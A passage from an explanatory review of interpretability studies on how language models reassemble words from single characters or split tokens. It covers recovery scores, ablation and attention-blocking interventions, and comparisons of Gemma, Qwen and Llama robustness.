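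A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. This embedding serves as the token's hidden state before the first layer. Yang and colleagues gave three models questions letter by letter and compared the hidden state at each letter with all the embeddings. They scored each match by the dot product of the hidden state and the embedding, and kept the five highest-scoring tokens at each position. If the state at the final "l" of "natural" matches the embedding of the whole token "natural", the network has presumably put the word back together.

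The recovery score of a layer is

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|,

where T is the set of different tokens in the normal version of the text and P is the set of all tokens that appear among the five best matches at any position. "What is natural gas?" normally has five tokens: "What", "is", "natural", "gas" and "?". If a layer's matches include all of them except "natural", R is 4/5, or 80 percent.

The score in this example is probably slightly too high because it counts the question mark, a single character that is the same token in both versions and so needs no assembly. Leaving it out would reduce the score to 3/4.

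On the four multiple-choice tests, the three models' best layers scored between 51.1 and 96.8 percent. Gemma-2-9B recovered most tokens in its early layers. Llama-3.2-3B recovered only about a quarter in its early layers, but its score rose sharply in the middle and late layers.

Because P combines all positions, a token might count as recovered when the match comes from outside its own letters. For example, the state at the space before "gas" might match "gas" only because the network is predicting that word next. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the letters of each token. The scores were slightly lower, but the pattern across layers was the same. It also stayed the same when they kept anywhere from one to twenty matches per position.

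The models probably didn't have to find most word boundaries themselves. The one prompt that the paper shows in full keeps the spaces as separate symbols. The task is therefore easier than the one Hahn and Baroni gave their networks, which read text without spaces.

### Removing the recovered token

Decoding a token from a hidden state does not prove that the model uses it, so Yang and colleagues tried to remove it. For each letter of a token, they changed the hidden state to

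h′ = h − (h·w)w,

where w is the token's output embedding, the list of numbers that the model uses to score that token as a possible next one. They did this in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last.

Removing the tokens reduced accuracy substantially when removal started in the early layers, where the tokens first become recoverable. As the starting layer moved later, accuracy soon returned to nearly its normal level for character input. The contrast was clearest in Llama, where removal from the early layers onwards greatly reduced accuracy even though few tokens were recoverable there, while removal after the late rise in recovery had little effect. Most of the tokens that can be decoded from Llama's late layers are therefore apparently not needed for the answer.

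The damage from early interventions is weaker evidence than it seems, because an intervention that starts earlier also changes the hidden state in more layers. Almost any harmful change would therefore do more damage the earlier it started. Yang and colleagues report no control in which they removed random directions, or the directions of unrelated tokens, from the same positions and layers.

The intervention may also fail to remove the intended component. The formula removes the whole component along w only if w has length 1. If the squared length of w were 3, for example, the component would change sign and double in size. Another problem is that the recovery score uses input embeddings, while the intervention uses output embeddings. These are the same in the Gemma and Llama models but not in Qwen2.5-7B, so in Qwen the researchers removed a different direction from the one they measured.

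An earlier study, *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), included the missing control. It used Llama-2-7B and split words that are normally one token into two or more pieces. Besides attention, each layer of this model has a feed-forward step, a small network that processes each position separately. The researchers cancelled the feed-forward steps that added something resembling the whole word to the state at the word's last piece. This affected only about 5 percent of layers.

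For words ending in "-ing", "-ion" and "-est", such as "eat" + "ing", cancelling steps chosen for their resemblance to the whole word reduced the share that could be decoded as that word from 85 to 18 percent. Cancelling the same number of random steps had little or no effect. Part of the drop follows from the method, because the researchers used resemblance to the word both to choose the steps and to measure the result.

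Their test with countries avoids this problem because it measured the model's answers. The model gave the right capital 88 percent of the time when the country's name was split in two. Cancelling the steps that resembled the country's name reduced this to 41 percent, and cancelling random steps reduced it to 74 percent. So general damage could account for 14 of the 47 points lost, and the other 33 are good evidence that the model used the rebuilt name. A similar control could change the interpretation of Yang and colleagues' results by a similar amount.

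### Blocking attention among a word's letters

A network must combine information about six letters to rebuild "France", and only attention moves information between positions in a transformer. In their other intervention, Yang and colleagues stopped the letters of each token from attending to one another. The letters could still attend to the rest of the text, and later positions could still attend to every letter.

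Blocking this attention from the early layers onwards reduced accuracy substantially, while blocking it only in later layers did much less harm. As before, starting earlier also meant blocking it in more layers. But when the researchers blocked it in only the first five layers, recovery scores fell in all three models on all four tests. This links early attention among the letters to recovery, though it doesn't show that the fall in recovery caused the drop in accuracy.

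They examined one question more closely, "What is the capital of France?", and blocked attention only among the letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, while "Rome" had 0.17, "Berlin" 0.12 and "Madrid" 0.07. The model still gave the names of cities, so the intervention had not disabled it altogether. But the model could mostly no longer identify the country, even though the position that produced the answer could still attend to all six letters. This suggests that the model depends on combining the letters within the word, and cannot easily compensate later if that step is blocked. This is a single example, however, and blocking attention among six letters of another word in the question would have been a useful comparison.

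### High recovery and poor answers

If word recovery explained why models tolerate single characters, models that recover more tokens should lose less accuracy. The table gives each model's range over the four tests.

| Model | Highest recovery score (%) | Normal accuracy (%) | Points lost with characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7–96.8 | 80.7–96.8 | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1–55.4 | 85.3–95.6 | 2.3–9.1 |
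| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9–71.2 | 73.9–88.6 | 30.8–35.8 |

The share of tokens a model recovered did not predict how much accuracy it lost. Qwen recovered the fewest tokens and Gemma recovered nearly all of them, but both lost about equally little accuracy. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen and lost several times as much accuracy. Llama also lost 33.4 points on the test where it recovered 55.9 percent of tokens and 33.8 points on the test where it recovered 71.2 percent.

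The highest score may be the wrong measure, since Llama reached it in late layers, where removing the tokens hardly mattered. Yang and colleagues tested four more models and found that early recovery is associated with robustness within a model family, such as the larger and smaller versions of Gemma. But they also found models from different families with similar recovery curves and very different losses, and they could not trace the difference to any single design feature.

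Size does not explain the gap between the models either. The Llama model was less than half as large as the Qwen model, but Zheng and colleagues had already found a gap on the same four tests between models of similar size. Llama-3.1-8B lost between 20.0 and 22.4 points, and Qwen-2.5-7B lost between 2.6 and 9.2.

Qwen may also recover more words than the score detects. The score counts a word only if the hidden state resembles the word's input embedding, but a network could represent "natural" in some other form that later layers can use equally well. A probe trained on Qwen's hidden states after ordinary tokens and tested on its states after single letters might find words that the score misses.

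Alternatively, the models may differ in what they do with a word after recognising it. Zheng and colleagues asked two versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words that had been split in unusual ways. The base version, trained only to continue text, succeeded 90.8 percent of the time, and the version trained to follow instructions succeeded 92.0 percent of the time. Both were close to chance at telling an unusually split word from a misspelled one. Yet the base version could not write a sensible answer to a prompt split into single characters. The base version of OLMo-2 failed in the same way, and one of its answers about a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that base models imitate the spelling mistakes that the input seems to contain, whereas instruction training teaches models to answer fluently whatever the question looks like.

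Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found a similar effect of training in OLMo-2-7B. The model's success on programming problems whose text was split into tokens in unusual ways rose gradually during pretraining and jumped when instruction training began. Yang and colleagues' three models had all received instruction training, so whether a model received it cannot explain the gap between Llama and Qwen, but differences in how the developers did it might.

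The results for English may not apply to other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested newer or larger models from the same three families in 27 languages. When given single characters, Llama-3.1-8B lost 41 percent of its normal performance on average, Gemma-3-12B lost 21 percent and Qwen3-8B lost 16 percent. Unusual splits hurt performance more in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. This might be partly because the models have fewer whole-word tokens to recover in those languages, but the study did not measure recovery.

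### Where the pieces of a word come together

Kaplan and colleagues found that the whole word usually becomes decodable at the position of its last piece. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found that the states at these positions also lose information in the early layers about the preceding tokens, as one might expect if the whole replaces its parts. The byte-level network of Wang and colleagues likewise attended to the ends of words when it copied them. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified which steps in a subword model combine the pieces.

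The experiment used 8,933 English words that are single tokens for Llama-2-7B and split them into pieces. The measure of success was the cosine between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state for the intact word, near the end of the network. This measure does not rely on the input embeddings, and it is related to the model's predictions. Among the fifth of splits with the highest cosines, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth.

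Some splits worked much better than others. "Po" + "or" came close to the intact "poor" (0.91), but "err" + "or" was much further from "error" (0.48). Both splits end in "or", so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the piece before it. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of a single attention step at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run and checked whether the state came to resemble "poor".

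The step that mattered most was in the second layer. Over thousands of such pairs, copying its output raised the average cosine with the other word from 0.44 to 0.69. A perfect result would have been 0.91, the average for the successful splits themselves, so the copy closed 53 percent of the gap:

(0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 0.53.

Copying from an unrelated word closed only 8 percent of the gap. The effect was also largely specific to pieces of words. On a measure suited to both cases, the same intervention closed 50.8 percent of the gap for split words, but 6.2 percent for pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

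They then used pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". With these pairs, attention brings almost the same information to the last position in both runs, and copying its output closed only 1 percent of the gap. Copying the output of the feed-forward step in the same layer closed 53 percent. So attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last position, and the feed-forward step combines it with the piece already there.

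Longer words take a few more layers. In a 32-layer network, with layers numbered from zero, the state at the last piece contained enough information to close 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. In the longer words, the middle pieces pass on information from the first. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models. For two-piece words, the process took one to five layers in models that encode the relative positions of tokens by rotating their internal states, and five to ten in models that learn a separate code for each absolute position.

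Their examples also suggest that the process does not depend on morphemes. "Sh" + "own" was very close to the intact "shown" (0.96), but "show" + "n", which separates the verb from its ending, was not (0.29). After "show" + "n", the model's most likely continuation was "ights", as if the "n" had begun the word "nights". Similarly, "ad" + "vanced" worked but "advance" + "d" did not. The researchers selected these extreme cases, and a single final letter may be hard to interpret wherever the word is split. Kaplan and colleagues' 85 percent for words like "eat" + "ing" shows that splitting a word before a suffix is not a problem when the suffix is longer. Comparing suffixes with other final pieces of the same length could separate the effects of length and morpheme boundaries.

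Busigin and Pinter could study only words that the tokenizer stores as single tokens, because they needed the intact word for comparison. This excludes most rare names and technical terms, where a model would have to build a unit that is not in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues tested words that normally consist of several tokens. They inserted the hidden state from a word's last token into a prompt asking Llama-2-7B to repeat the word, and the model produced the whole word from at least one layer's state in 77.4 percent of cases. But a state that listed the word's pieces in order would also let the model repeat it, so this test does not show whether the model had joined them into a new unit.
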